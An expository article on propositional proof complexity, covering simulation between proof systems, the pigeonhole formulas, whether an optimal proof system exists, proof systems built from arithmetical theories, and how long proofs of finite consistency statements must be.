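# Optimal proof systems and whether one fixed proof checker can be best

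## Proof systems and how their strength is compared

Proof complexity is the branch of logic and theoretical computer science that studies how long proofs have to be. A proof system is a fast procedure that checks proofs and accepts them only for true statements. The same statement can have a short proof in one system and only enormously long proofs in another, so it is natural to ask whether some single system is best. *Propositional Proof Systems, the Consistency of First Order Theories* (Krajíček and Pudlák, 1989) gave that question its present form: is there an optimal system, one whose proofs are never more than polynomially longer than those of any other system? The question concerns propositional logic, one of the simplest logics, and is still open.

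### Formulas, tautologies and proofs

A propositional formula is built from variables, each either true or false, using "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). A truth assignment gives every variable a value, which determines the value of the whole formula. A tautology is a formula that is true under every assignment. For example, p ∨ ¬p is a tautology, but p ∨ q is not, because it is false when both variables are false. TAUT is the set of all tautologies.

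A truth table can test any formula, but a formula with n variables needs 2^n rows, which grows from 8 rows for three variables to about 10^33 for 110. A proof is useful when it is shorter than the truth table.

Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, defined a proof system as a function f from finite strings onto TAUT that is computable in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. If f(w) = A, then w is a proof of A. Because f is onto TAUT, every value of f is a tautology (soundness) and every tautology is a value of f (completeness). The definition doesn't mention axioms or rules, but it covers ordinary logical calculi. For these, f outputs the last line if the string is a valid derivation, and otherwise outputs some fixed tautology such as p ∨ ¬p, so that every value of f is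 still a tautology.

An equivalent definition uses a relation, "w is a proof of A", between strings and formulas. The relation must be decidable in polynomial time, and a formula A must be a tautology exactly when it has a proof w. This is closer to what a proof checker does in practice, which is to take a formula and a proof and output yes or no. Given the function f, the relation holds for (A, w) when f(w) = A. Given the relation, f maps each string that codes a pair (A, w) in the relation to A, and every other string to a fixed tautology.

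The time limit for checking a proof depends on the length of the proof, not the length of the formula. *Algebraic Proof Complexity* (2016) explains that a proof may therefore be far longer than the tautology it proves. A complete truth table, for example, is impractically long but still a legitimate proof, because a machine can check it quickly relative to its length. The definition does not specify how to find a proof.

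This definition is very broad. For example, the clause p ∨ ¬q ∨ r can be written as the equation (1 − p)·q·(1 − r) = 0, with p² = p, q² = q and r² = r restricting the variables to 0 and 1. Deriving 1 = 0 from such equations shows that no assignment satisfies the original clauses, so the derivation counts as a propositional proof. Krajíček (2019), in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, sees it as a great advantage that one definition covers both calculations like this and the textbook calculi.

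### Simulation

The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Comparisons between systems ignore polynomial increases in length, from n to at most n^c for some constant c. Changes of notation and small changes of rules usually cause increases of about this size. A polynomial applied to a polynomial is also a polynomial, so these increases can still be ignored across a chain of comparisons. Exponential increases still count, and they are much larger. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2^n has 31 digits.

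A proof system P simulates a proof system Q if there is a single polynomial p such that every formula with a Q-proof of length n has a P-proof of length at most p(n). P p-simulates Q if a polynomial-time algorithm g turns each Q-proof w into a P-proof g(w) of the same formula. Every p-simulation is a simulation, since an algorithm cannot write more symbols than it takes steps. The converse need not hold, because simulation only requires the short P-proof to exist, even if no efficient algorithm can compute it from the Q-proof.

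Krajíček points out that the field keeps both simulation and p-simulation because a positive result is strongest as a p-simulation, which comes with a translation, and a negative result is strongest as a failure of plain simulation. Such a failure means that some family of tautologies has polynomial-length proofs in Q but not in P.

### Resolution, Frege systems and abbreviations

Resolution proves a formula by deriving a contradiction from its negation. The negation is written as a collection of clauses, each an "or" of variables and negated variables. The only rule infers C ∨ D from C ∨ x and D ∨ ¬x. The derivation, called a refutation, is complete when it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies.

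A Frege system is the usual textbook calculus. It has finitely many axiom schemes and rules, such as "from A and A → B infer B", and its lines can be any formulas, not only clauses. The rules must be sound and strong enough to derive every logical consequence of any given formulas. Textbooks choose different axioms, but Cook and Reckhow showed that the choice hardly matters. If two Frege systems have the same connectives, each rule of the first is a valid inference, so the second has a fixed derivation of it. Replacing every step of a proof in the first system with the matching derivation, with the right formulas substituted in, gives a proof in the second. The number of lines and the length of the longest line each grow by at most a constant factor. Natural deduction belongs to the same class, so authors often speak of "the" Frege system.

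Extended Frege lets a Frege proof abbreviate formulas with new variables. At any point, the proof may add a line q ≡ D, where D is any formula and q is a variable that does not occur in D, in any earlier line, or in the formula finally proved. This is sound because any assignment to the other variables can be extended to satisfy the new line by giving q the value of D. Grigori Tseitin had earlier proposed the same idea for resolution, creating extended resolution. Extended Frege and extended resolution p-simulate each other.

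Intuition about the relative strength of proof systems is not very reliable. Cook and Reckhow considered Frege systems with a substitution rule, which allows the variables in any formula already proved to be replaced with other formulas. They showed that these systems p-simulate extended Frege and thought that the converse might be false. Martin Dowd later found that the converse is true, and Krajíček and Pudlák gave an explicit translation.

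### The pigeonhole formulas

Four pigeons cannot occupy three holes with at most one pigeon in each. To express this in propositional logic, let the variable x(i,j) mean that pigeon i sits in hole j, which gives 12 variables. Four clauses require each pigeon to have a hole, for example x(1,1) ∨ x(1,2) ∨ x(1,3). Another 18 clauses, one for each hole and each pair of pigeons, forbid sharing, for example ¬x(1,1) ∨ ¬x(2,1). No assignment satisfies all 22 clauses, so the negation of their conjunction is a tautology. With n pigeons and n − 1 holes, the formula has size roughly n³.

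The proof that Cook and Reckhow gave is by induction: remove one pigeon and one hole, and repeat. With four pigeons, send pigeon 4 away and close hole 3. If one of the other pigeons was in hole 3, it moves to the hole that pigeon 4 has left. Six abbreviations describe the new seating, for pigeons 1 to 3 and holes 1 and 2:

y(i,j) ≡ x(i,j) ∨ (x(i,3) ∧ x(4,j)).

One can derive nine clauses in the variables y from the original 22 clauses. They state that three pigeons sit in two holes and no two share a hole. A second round uses two more abbreviations, z(i,1) ≡ y(i,1) ∨ (y(i,2) ∧ y(3,1)) for i = 1, 2. It derives the clauses z(1,1), z(2,1) and ¬z(1,1) ∨ ¬z(2,1), which state that two pigeons sit in one hole without sharing it. Two resolution steps then finish the refutation.

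For n pigeons this takes on the order of n⁴ lines, each of length proportional to n, so the whole proof has length on the order of n⁵. Without abbreviations the number of lines is of the same order, but every round triples the length of the formulas. For 21 pigeons there are 19 rounds, so the formulas grow by a factor of 3^19, which is more than a billion, whereas 21⁵ is about four million.

Plain resolution cannot introduce abbreviations. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial bounds the length of its shortest proofs of the pigeonhole formulas, although extended resolution has proofs of polynomial length. Buss and Turán (1988), in *Resolution proofs of generalized pigeonhole principles*, proved an exponential lower bound even when the pigeons outnumber the holes by a constant factor, such as two to one. This bound also covers the original case, because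 a refutation for n pigeons is also a refutation for more pigeons and the same holes. Resolution therefore does not simulate extended resolution, whereas extended resolution trivially simulates resolution because every resolution proof is an extended resolution proof that uses no abbreviations.

Frege systems, by contrast, have polynomial-length proofs of the pigeonhole formulas, as Samuel Buss showed in 1987. His proofs formalise a counting argument instead of the induction that produced the billion-symbol formulas above. Nobody has yet found tautologies that provably need more than polynomial-length proofs in a Frege system, and *Algebraic Proof Complexity* describes such a lower bound as a breakthrough still to be made. Krajíček notes that, as far as anyone can prove, a Frege system might have short proofs of every tautology.

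### Short proofs for all tautologies, and NP = coNP

A proof system is polynomially bounded if a single polynomial p gives every tautology A a proof of length at most p(|A|), where |A| is the length of A. Whether such a system exists is a question about complexity classes, which sort sets of strings by the effort needed to recognise their members. Six classes matter for what follows, with n the length of the input:

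- P: an algorithm decides membership in polynomial time.
- NP: every member, and no non-member, has a certificate of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- coNP: the complement of the set is in NP, so non-members have the short certificates.
- E: an algorithm decides membership in time 2^O(n), that is, at most 2^(cn) for some constant c.
- NE: members have certificates of length 2^O(n), checkable within time 2^O(n).
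- coNE: the complement of the set is in NE.

(Krajíček and Pudlák write EXP and NEXP for E and NE; most authors now use those names for larger classes.)

TAUT is in coNP, because one falsifying assignment certifies that a formula is not a tautology. It is also as hard as any set in coNP. By Cook's 1971 theorem, for every set L in coNP there is a polynomial-time function g such that a string x belongs to L exactly when the formula g(x) is a tautology.

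Cook and Reckhow used this to show that a polynomially bounded proof system exists exactly when NP = coNP. If such a system exists, then a short proof of g(x) is a certificate that x belongs to L, and the proof system checks it in polynomial time. Every coNP set is therefore in NP, and taking complements gives the reverse inclusion. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then TAUT is in NP, so every tautology has a short certificate, and the procedure that checks these certificates is a polynomially bounded proof system.

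If no proof system is polynomially bounded, then P ≠ NP, because P is closed under complement and NP would not be. This suggests how hard the question is. Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional system is polynomially bounded. Optimality is a weaker requirement, since an optimal system may need very long proofs as long as every other system needs them too.

### From theories to proof systems

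The systems so far manipulate propositional formulas directly. Another way to prove that a formula A is a tautology is to prove the statement "A is a tautology" in a mathematical theory. Here a theory is a consistent set of axioms about the natural numbers that is recognisable in polynomial time and strong enough for reasoning about computations. Formulas, proofs and other strings are coded as numbers.

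"Strong enough" means that the theory includes S^1_2, a weak arithmetic due to Buss. Pudlák (2017), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, uses it as his base theory and remarks that the choice makes essentially no difference. S^1_2 has addition, multiplication, and an operation that takes two numbers to one whose length is the product of their lengths, but it has no exponentiation. Its induction proceeds by halving. If a property holds of 0, and holds of x whenever it holds of x/2 rounded down, then it holds of every number. This induction is allowed only for properties of the NP form, "there is a certificate of polynomial length such that ...". We will later need the fact that if a computation accepts its input, then S^1_2 has a proof that it accepts, of length polynomial in the length of the computation. The proof is essentially a transcript of the computation with a short verification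 of every step. In particular, if d is a proof of some sentence in a theory T, then S^1_2 has a proof of this fact that is only polynomially longer than d. There is no comparable guarantee for the claim that no accepting computation exists, and there may be no better way to prove it than going through all the candidates.

Krajíček and Pudlák turn a true theory T into a propositional proof system P(T), in which a proof of a formula A is a T-proof of the sentence "A is a tautology". Such a proof can be checked in polynomial time. The system is complete because T can prove that any given tautology is one by a check of every assignment, though the proof may be long. It is sound because T proves only true sentences, but consistency would be enough. If A is not a tautology, some assignment falsifies it, and a short computation shows this. T can carry out that computation and so proves that A is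 not a tautology, which means that T cannot also prove that A is a tautology if T is consistent.

Proofs in P(T) can use general theorems. If T proves the pigeonhole principle for all n, it can prove each pigeonhole formula by substituting the number and checking that the formula has the right shape, without a new induction. If T is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, most of current mathematics is available for proving tautologies. Krajíček and Pudlák observed that even the weakest case, P(S^1_2), p-simulates all the ordinary propositional systems, including extended Frege. They suspected that it is strictly stronger, but could not prove it.

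## What "best" means for a proof system

A proof system P for TAUT, the set of tautologies, is optimal if it simulates every proof system for TAUT. This means that for every such system Q there is a polynomial p such that every formula with a Q-proof of length n has a P-proof of length at most p(n). P is p-optimal if it p-simulates every proof system for TAUT, which means that for every Q there is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns each Q-proof into a P-proof of the same formula. Every p-optimal system is optimal. Krajíček and Pudlák introduced both notions. Egidy (2026) still uses these definitions and says that whether TAUT has an optimal proof system is open, though the conjectured answer is no.

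### The order of the quantifiers

The system P must be the same for all rivals, but the polynomial may depend on the rival. It could be n² for one rival and 50n⁷ for another, and the exponents need not have an upper bound across all rivals. The definition also doesn't require a method for finding p or g from the program for Q.

This order matters. Suppose one polynomial p had to work for every rival. For any tautology A, let Q_A be a Frege system with A as an extra axiom. Then A is its own Q_A-proof, of length |A|, so P would need a proof of A of length at most p(|A|). Since A could be any tautology, P would be polynomially bounded, and NP would equal coNP.

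With the quantifiers in the right order, Q_A does not count against the optimality of an ordinary Frege system. The Frege system has some proof of A, perhaps 10^100 symbols long, and it can simulate Q_A by placing that proof before any argument that uses the extra axiom. This adds only a constant length for this one rival, which the polynomial bound allows. A rival therefore counts against a system's optimality only if it shortens the proofs of infinitely many tautologies.

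Polynomial overhead can make proofs too long to use in practice. If P needs n² symbols where another system needs n, a 1,000-symbol proof becomes a 1,000,000-symbol proof. With n^10, it becomes 10^30 symbols long, too long for any computer to store. Now suppose P is optimal, and P′ accepts a P-proof only if enough blanks follow it to square its length. P′ is still optimal, although nearly all its proofs are much longer than necessary. So "best" means best up to a polynomial, and if one optimal system exists, there are infinitely many.

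### Short proofs and proofs that are easy to find

Every proof system proves every tautology, so an optimal system proves no more of them than any other. Gödel's incompleteness theorems concern sentences of arithmetic and do not make any tautology unprovable.

A polynomially bounded system is always optimal. Any program for Q needs at least |A| steps to output A, so |A| is at most polynomial in the length of a Q-proof of A. A proof of length polynomial in |A| therefore also has length polynomial in that of the Q-proof. Nobody knows whether every optimal system is polynomially bounded. In *Propositional Proof Complexity* (2002), notes from a course by Samuel Buss, Andersen uses "super" for polynomially bounded systems, whose proofs are short compared with the formula, and "maximal" for optimal ones, whose proofs are short compared with those of every other system.

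Krajíček, in his essay on the Cook–Reckhow definition, lists five possibilities that nobody can yet exclude:

- Polynomially bounded and p-optimal systems both exist. Any p-optimal system is then polynomially bounded as well, and there is no need to consider any other.
- A polynomially bounded system exists, but no p-optimal one. Every tautology then has a short proof in a single system, but other systems may make proofs easier to find.
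- A p-optimal system exists, but no polynomially bounded one. Some tautologies have only long proofs, but a search for proofs in any system can be replaced by a search in the p-optimal one.
- An optimal system exists, but neither of the other two kinds. Lower bounds on proof length need only consider the optimal system, while a search for proofs may still benefit from others.
- None of these systems exists, which Krajíček considers the most likely case.

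He adds that a Frege system might, for all anyone can prove, be the ideal system in any of the first four cases.

Finding proofs is a separate problem. Pudlák (2020), in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, calls a proof system automatable if, whenever a formula has a proof of length m, an algorithm can find a proof of it in time polynomial in m. The truth-table system is automatable because writing out a table takes time polynomial in the table's length, but it is one of the worst systems for proof length. A stronger system has shorter proofs, so the search algorithm has less time. Pudlák cites a theorem of Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller that even resolution is not automatable unless P = NP, and he expects the same of all but some weak systems.

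A p-optimal system would translate a proof already found in another system, but that doesn't mean a proof can be found quickly. Krajíček and Pudlák showed that a p-optimal system exists if and only if there is a certain best algorithm for recognising tautologies, but that algorithm need not be fast.

### A universal checker

*From Proof Complexity to Circuit Complexity via Interactive Protocols* (2024) points out that an unsound system can be polynomially bounded and simulate every other, so comparisons of proof length are meaningful only among sound systems. For example, a proof could consist of a program for any other system together with a proof in that system, and the checker could run the program on the proof. This system would simulate every other, but it would be unsound because it would also accept the program of a "system" that proves every formula.

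The obvious repair is to demand a proof that the rival is sound. Fix a true theory T, such as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory if its arithmetical theorems are true. A proof in the universal checker U has four parts:

- a program e for the rival system;
- a proof d in T of the soundness statement for e, that everything e proves is a tautology;
- a string w, which is the rival's own proof;
- a row of t marks, which sets a time limit.

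U checks d and then runs e on w for at most t steps. If e outputs a formula A within that time, U outputs A. If any check fails, U outputs p ∨ ¬p.

The marks are there because U must run in polynomial time. Some rivals need n² steps to check a proof of length n, others n³ or n⁵⁰, and no single polynomial bounds them all. The marks make the whole proof at least as many symbols long as the number of steps U takes to run e. For any fixed rival, they add only a polynomial number of symbols.

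U is sound because T proves only true sentences, so it certifies only sound programs. U is complete because T proves that the truth-table program is sound. U also p-simulates every system that T proves sound. The translation attaches the same e and d to every proof w and adds the marks. Suppose e has 10,000 symbols, d has 1,000,000, and e checks a proof of length n in n² steps. A 1,000-symbol proof then becomes one of about 2,011,000 symbols, of which 1,000,000 are marks. Most of the rest is the soundness proof d, whose length does not depend on w.

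### Why a soundness proof gives a simulation

In the system P(T), a proof of A is a proof in T that A is a tautology. P(T) can do the same without special machinery. If T proves that Q is sound, then P(T) p-simulates Q. Let s be a fixed T-proof that, for all w and A, if w is a Q-proof of A, then A is a tautology. The translation of a given Q-proof w of a formula A works as follows.

1. Run the program for Q on w and record the computation. This takes time polynomial in |w|.
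2. Turn the record into a proof in S^1_2, and hence in T, of the sentence "w is a Q-proof of A". As explained above, this proof is only polynomially longer than the record.
3. Write down s and apply it to this w and this A. The result is the sentence "if w is a Q-proof of A, then A is a tautology".
4. Combine the sentences from steps 2 and 3 to infer "A is a tautology".

The result is a T-proof that A is a tautology, so it is a P(T)-proof of A. Its length is |s| plus a polynomial in |w|. An algorithm can carry out every step in polynomial time, which makes this a p-simulation and not only a simulation.

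P(T) also p-simulates U. Given a U-proof with parts e, d, w and t, the same four steps work with d in place of s. Conversely, suppose π is a P(T)-proof of A, and let e be a program that outputs only A. T can prove e sound with a proof only polynomially longer than π, because π proves that A is a tautology. The program e, its soundness proof, an empty w and enough marks form a U-proof of A. The universal checker and P(T) therefore p-simulate each other, so the ability to run other people's checkers shortens proofs at most polynomially.

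Krajíček and Pudlák used the lemma in a slightly different form. Given a proof system Q, they added the soundness statement for Q as an axiom to a weak true theory. The resulting theory proves in one line that Q is sound, so the proof system built from it p-simulates Q. Thus for every proof system Q there is a true theory T, which may depend on Q, such that P(T) p-simulates Q. Optimality requires a single T that works for every Q.

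### Sound systems that a theory cannot certify

The lemma covers only the systems that T proves sound, and no theory T proves every sound system sound. Let M be any program, and let Q_M be a Frege system that also accepts a complete record of a halting run of M as a proof of the non-tautology p ∧ ¬p. A checker can recognise such a record in polynomial time. Q_M is sound exactly when M never halts. If T proved the soundness of every sound Q_M, one could decide whether any program M halts by running M while searching for a proof in T that Q_M is sound. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this. So for some program M that never halts, T does not prove that Q_M is sound.

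P(T) still simulates this Q_M. No record of a halting run exists, so Q_M accepts exactly the same proofs as the Frege system, which T proves is sound. The lemma's condition is therefore sufficient for simulation but not necessary. Whether T can prove soundness depends on the program that describes the proof system, while simulation depends only on which proofs the program accepts.

P(T) itself is another example, because it simulates itself but T does not prove that it is sound. If T were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including "p ∧ ¬p is a tautology", and P(T) would be unsound. The soundness of P(T) therefore implies the consistency of T, and T can prove this implication. If T also proved that P(T) is sound, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

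Stronger theories give more serious rivals to P(T). Let T′ be T with the additional axiom "T is consistent". T′ proves that P(T) is sound. Pudlák, building on a lemma of Krajíček, considers theories T that consist of S^1_2 plus one true axiom of a simple universal form. He shows that P(T) then p-simulates every system that T′ proves sound, so P(T) simulates more systems than the lemma alone would suggest. But T′ does not prove that P(T′) is sound, and nobody knows whether P(T) simulates P(T′). Pudlák thinks it reasonable to conjecture that P(T′) is strictly stronger. The answer depends on how long T's proofs that T′ has no short contradiction must be.

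If he is right, P(T) is not optimal for any such T. Adding the missing axiom would not help, because P(T′) would fall short of the next system in the same way. Even if he is wrong about some T, P(T) might still not be optimal, because it could fall short of other proof systems.

### Cook's theorem on extended resolution

Extended resolution, a much more elementary system than P(S^1_2), already p-simulates every proof system that S^1_2 proves sound. Stephen Cook proved this in 1975 for an equational theory called PV, and Buss's work carries it over to S^1_2. Krajíček and Pudlák state the theorem in two parts. First, S^1_2 proves that extended resolution is sound. Second, if S^1_2 proves that a proof system Q is sound, then extended resolution p-simulates Q, and S^1_2 proves that the translation works.

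Krajíček (2003), in *Proof complexity and arithmetic*, proves the corresponding results for a closely related theory and for extended Frege, which is p-equivalent to extended resolution. The soundness proof goes by induction on the lines. For any fixed assignment to the original variables, the claim is that some choice of values for the abbreviating variables makes the first u lines true. If line u + 1 introduces an abbreviation q ≡ D, giving q the value of D makes the line true. If it follows from earlier lines by a rule, it is true because they are. The last line contains no abbreviations, so it is true under the original assignment. The claim has the NP form, with the chosen values as its certificate, and S^1_2 allows induction for properties of this form.

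The second part requires translating arithmetic into propositional logic. For proofs and formulas of length up to n, a single propositional formula of size polynomial in n can express the soundness of Q. Its variables stand for the bits of a proof x, a formula y and an assignment z, and it means "if x is a Q-proof of y, then z satisfies y". The argument has three steps.

1. The fixed S^1_2-proof of soundness turns into an extended Frege proof of this formula for each n, of length polynomial in n. An induction becomes a chain of implications, one for each step. Abbreviations describe the objects that the arithmetical proof claims to exist.
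2. Given a Q-proof w of A, substitute the bits of w for x and the bits of A for y. The condition "w is a Q-proof of A" is now a definite calculation, which extended Frege can verify line by line.
3. What remains is "z satisfies A", where z is an arbitrary assignment. A short derivation turns this back into A.

Steps 2 and 3 do not depend on where the proofs of the soundness formulas come from. In general, if a polynomial-time algorithm can write P-proofs of the soundness formulas for Q, then P p-simulates Q. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) describes this as a classic fact going back to Cook.

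Dowd's result on the substitution rule shows how useful this is. Substitution preserves tautologies because, under any assignment, the truth values of the substituted formulas form another assignment, and the original formula is true under every assignment. S^1_2 can carry out this argument, so it proves that Frege systems with substitution are sound. By Cook's theorem, extended resolution then p-simulates them, so nobody has to design the translation by hand.

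Krajíček describes extended Frege as optimal relative to S^1_2, because it is the strongest system that S^1_2 proves sound. Pudlák points out that P(S^1_2) simulates, among others, systems that reason with quantifiers over propositional variables, which extended Frege most likely cannot simulate. This does not conflict with Cook's theorem, because S^1_2 does not prove that P(S^1_2) is sound.

### Why S^1_2 cannot refute the p-optimality of extended resolution

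S^1_2 cannot show that extended resolution is not p-optimal by means of a specific rival Q. It would have to prove that Q is sound and, for every polynomial-time translation f, that f fails on some Q-proof. But if S^1_2 proves that Q is sound, Cook's theorem supplies a particular f and a proof in S^1_2 that f always succeeds. S^1_2 would then be inconsistent.

Krajíček and Pudlák say that the p-optimality of extended resolution is consistent with S^1_2 in a "schematic" way, because the argument treats one rival at a time. They compare this with a theorem of Buss: if S^1_2 proves that a property has both an NP form and a coNP form, it proves that some polynomial-time algorithm decides the property. Neither result shows that S^1_2 is consistent with the general statement about all proof systems or all properties. Cook's theorem also leaves open a refutation in a stronger theory, using a rival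 whose soundness S^1_2 cannot prove, and P(S^1_2) is the natural candidate for that rival.

A similar argument applies to NP = coNP, in a result that goes back to Alex Wilkie. If S^1_2 proved this, it would prove that some system of polynomial-length certificates for tautologies is sound and complete. Extended resolution would p-simulate that system, and S^1_2 would prove that extended resolution is polynomially bounded. A family of tautologies without polynomial-length proofs in extended resolution would therefore show that S^1_2 does not prove NP = coNP, but nobody has found such a family.

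## How long it takes to prove that a theory has no short contradiction

Whether a consistency axiom makes P(T) a stronger proof system depends on how long the proofs of finite consistency statements are. For a theory T, the finite consistency statement Con_T(n) is the sentence that no proof in T of at most n bits derives a contradiction.

T is consistent if Con_T(n) holds for every n. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove that Con_T(n) holds for every n, but the theorem does not apply to a single n. There are finitely many strings of length at most n, so T can prove Con_T(n) by checking them one at a time. A theory can thus prove every instance of a general statement without proving the statement itself. *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) discusses a similar case in Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers with induction for every arithmetical property.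 Andrzej Mostowski showed in 1952 that Peano arithmetic proves the consistency of each of its finite fragments. Any contradiction in Peano arithmetic would occur in some finite fragment, yet Peano arithmetic does not prove its own consistency.

Since T proves every true sentence Con_T(n), what remains to be settled is the length of the shortest proof.

### The case n = 1,000,000

*Proving Peano Arithmetic Partially Consistent?* (2017), a blog post on logic and complexity, considers the statement that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of at most 1,000,000 bits. The statement is short because 1,000,000 is written in binary, which takes only 20 digits. In general, the length of Con_T(n) grows in proportion to log n.

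A program can check one candidate proof in time nearly proportional to its length, but there are about 2^1,000,000 candidates, a number with 301,030 digits, and no computer could check them all. A shorter proof that none of them leads to a contradiction would be useful, since by the post's estimate a million bits cover every proof that most people will ever write or read. That is plausible for proofs of the length found in textbooks, but a fully formal proof with every step written out can be much longer than a million bits, which is only 125 kilobytes.

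The problem is trivial in a stronger theory. Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent can prove that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of length 1,000,000 or less, by substituting 1,000,000 for n in the axiom. Such a proof has length proportional to log n, but the axiom is stronger than the statement being proved. For a theory T, the problem is harder when the proof must be in T itself or in a weaker theory.

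### A lower bound from self-reference

For every theory T there is an ε > 0 such that every T-proof of Con_T(n) has length at least n^ε. This theorem is from an unpublished 1979 manuscript by Friedman, who recounts it in *Goedel's Second* (2017). Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, outlines the argument, which adapts a standard proof of Gödel's theorem.

For some constant k, whenever a sentence has a T-proof of length m, T can prove this fact in length at most m^k. Let δ be smaller than 1/k. For each n, Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence D that is equivalent in T to "D has no T-proof of length at most n^δ".

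1. Suppose D had a T-proof of length at most n^δ. T could verify that proof and would thereby prove that D has a short proof, which amounts to ¬D. T would then be inconsistent. So D has no such proof, which means that D is true and that all its T-proofs are longer than n^δ.
2. The contradiction in step 1 would have length about n^(δk), which is less than n for large n. So if D were false, T would have a contradiction of length at most n. T can prove this itself, as the implication from Con_T(n) to D, and the length of that proof is negligible compared with any power of n.
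3. Now suppose T had a proof of Con_T(n) of length n^ε, with ε smaller than δ. Together with the implication from step 2 it would give a proof of D shorter than n^δ, which step 1 rules out.

The exponent depends on how long a verification is compared with the proof it verifies. In 1979 Friedman assumed that its length is the square of the proof's length, and his argument used verification twice, which gave n^(1/4). He later found that one use is enough, which gives n^(1/2), and he now suspects that a verification need be only a little longer than the original proof. Pudlák had already obtained a bound of order n/(log n)² for a calculus in which a proof may name any object already shown to exist. For n = 1,000,000, these three bounds are about 32, 1,000 and 2,500, ignoring constant factors.

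These bounds are small, but the sentence is much shorter. For n = 2^1000, one can write Con_T(n) with a numeral of about a thousand binary digits. Even with the exponent 1/4, its proofs have length at least proportional to 2^250, which is far more than any computer could store.

The lower bound also implies Gödel's second theorem. If T proved its own consistency, it could prove each Con_T(n) by substitution, with a proof of length proportional to log n, which is below the lower bound n^ε for large n. Pudlák finds this route unnatural but sometimes useful. He used similar estimates to show that S_2, which extends S^1_2 with stronger induction, cannot prove even a restricted form of the consistency of S^1_2.

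### Short proofs from partial truth definitions

Friedman asked whether T has proofs of Con_T(n) of polynomial length. In 1986, Pudlák found such proofs for every finitely axiomatised sequential theory, although Krajíček and Pudlák remark that one might suspect them to be exponentially long. A theory is sequential if it can code finite sequences of its objects and extend any sequence by any further object. Even very weak theories of arithmetic are sequential. The result also covers some theories with infinitely many axioms that follow a suitable pattern, including Peano arithmetic and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. For finitely axiomatised sequential theories, Pudlák later improved the bound to a constant times n, again for the calculus with names.

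The usual way to prove a theory consistent is to show that its axioms are true and that its rules lead from truths to truths. Every theorem is then true, so 0 = 1 is not a theorem. This argument cannot be carried out in T for T itself, because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of T defines truth for all sentences of T. But a proof of length n contains only formulas of length at most n, so a partial truth definition that covers those formulas is enough.

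We can build such definitions in stages. Let Tr_k define truth for formulas with at most k nested connectives and quantifiers. Tr_0 covers the simplest formulas, such as equations. Tr_{k+1} reduces the truth of a formula to the truth of its parts. For example, A ∧ B is true if A and B are both true, ¬A is true if A is not, and "for all v, A" is true if A is true for every value of v. A formula with free variables is true or false only for given values of those variables. T must be sequential so that it can code these values as a sequence.

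Written out directly, these definitions are too long. The clause for A ∧ B alone mentions Tr_k twice, and with two copies at each stage Tr_100 would contain 2^100 copies of Tr_0. The remedy is to replace "Tr_k(A) and Tr_k(B)" by

for every z, if z = A or z = B, then Tr_k(z),

which contains Tr_k only once. This does not yet work for clauses that use both "A is true" and "A is not true". Robert Solovay solved the problem by defining the relation "y is the truth value of x" instead. Truth and falsity are then both affirmative statements about this relation, so one copy is again enough. Each stage now adds a nearly constant number of symbols, and the length of Tr_n is at most of order n log n. Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, carries out this construction and shows that T has polynomial-length proofs of the clauses for all connectives and quantifiers.

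The T-proof of Con_T(n) then has four parts.

1. All axioms are true according to Tr_n. The logical axioms follow from the clauses. For each of T's own axioms A, T proves that Tr_n holds of A exactly if A, and A is available as an axiom.
2. The rules of inference preserve truth according to Tr_n.
3. In every T-proof of length at most n, the first line is true. If the first line is true, so are the first two, and so on up to n lines. T might lack an induction axiom for a statement as complex as this, but it can write out the n steps separately.
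4. The sentence 0 = 1 is not true according to Tr_n, so no T-proof of length at most n ends with it.

Each part has polynomial length, so the whole proof does too. A polynomial-time algorithm can write these proofs, and Pudlák adds that S^1_2 proves that the algorithm works for every n. T contains S^1_2, so T proves that, for every n, Con_T(n) has a proof in T. T still cannot prove that every Con_T(n) is true, because T does not prove that its own theorems are true.

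### The conjectures CON^N and CON^N+

A proof in T that T has no short contradiction would not reassure anyone who doubts T, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. For this reason Pudlák thinks that the important part of Gödel's theorem is not that T fails to prove its own consistency. What matters is a consequence: no theory proves the consistency of all other consistent theories. He conjectures that this has a counterpart for proofs of polynomial length:

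- CON^N: for every theory S there is a theory T such that no polynomial in n bounds the length of the shortest S-proofs of Con_T(n).

The N stands for "nonuniform", because the conjecture concerns only the length of the proofs, not whether an algorithm can write them quickly. *New relations and separations of conjectures about incompleteness in the finite domain* (Khaniki, 2019) restates Krajíček and Pudlák's result that the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that TAUT has no optimal proof system.

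CON^N does not specify how much stronger T has to be. A second conjecture does:

- CON^N+: for all theories S and T, if T proves that S is consistent, then no polynomial in n bounds the length of the shortest S-proofs of Con_T(n).

CON^N+ implies CON^N, because for any S one can take T to be S^1_2 with the extra axiom "S is consistent".

Pudlák supports this choice of condition with an argument about repeated extensions. Let T_1 be T with the axiom "T is consistent", and T_2 be T_1 with the axiom "T_1 is consistent". Suppose that each theory in such a sequence has polynomial-length proofs of the next theory's finite consistency. If T_2 had a contradiction of length at most n, T_1 could verify this with a proof only polynomially longer. But T_1 also has a polynomial-length proof that T_2 has no such contradiction, so T_1 would have a contradiction of length at most q(n) for some polynomial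 q. This argument can be formalized in T, which has a polynomial-length proof that T_1 has no contradiction of length q(n), so T has a polynomial-length proof of Con_T2(n). The same reasoning gives T polynomial-length proofs of finite consistency after any fixed number of extensions. This makes the conjecture plausible but does not prove it.

The method of partial truth definitions also gives less for T_1 than for T. Pudlák points out that if some algorithm writes a T-proof of Con_T1(n) for every n, T_1 cannot prove that it does. T_1 proves that T is consistent, and hence that T proves no false Con_T1(n), because T could verify any counterexample. If T_1 also proved that T has a proof of every Con_T1(n), it would prove its own consistency. The argument does not show that the T-proofs must be long, since it applies equally to an algorithm that writes out the exhaustive search.

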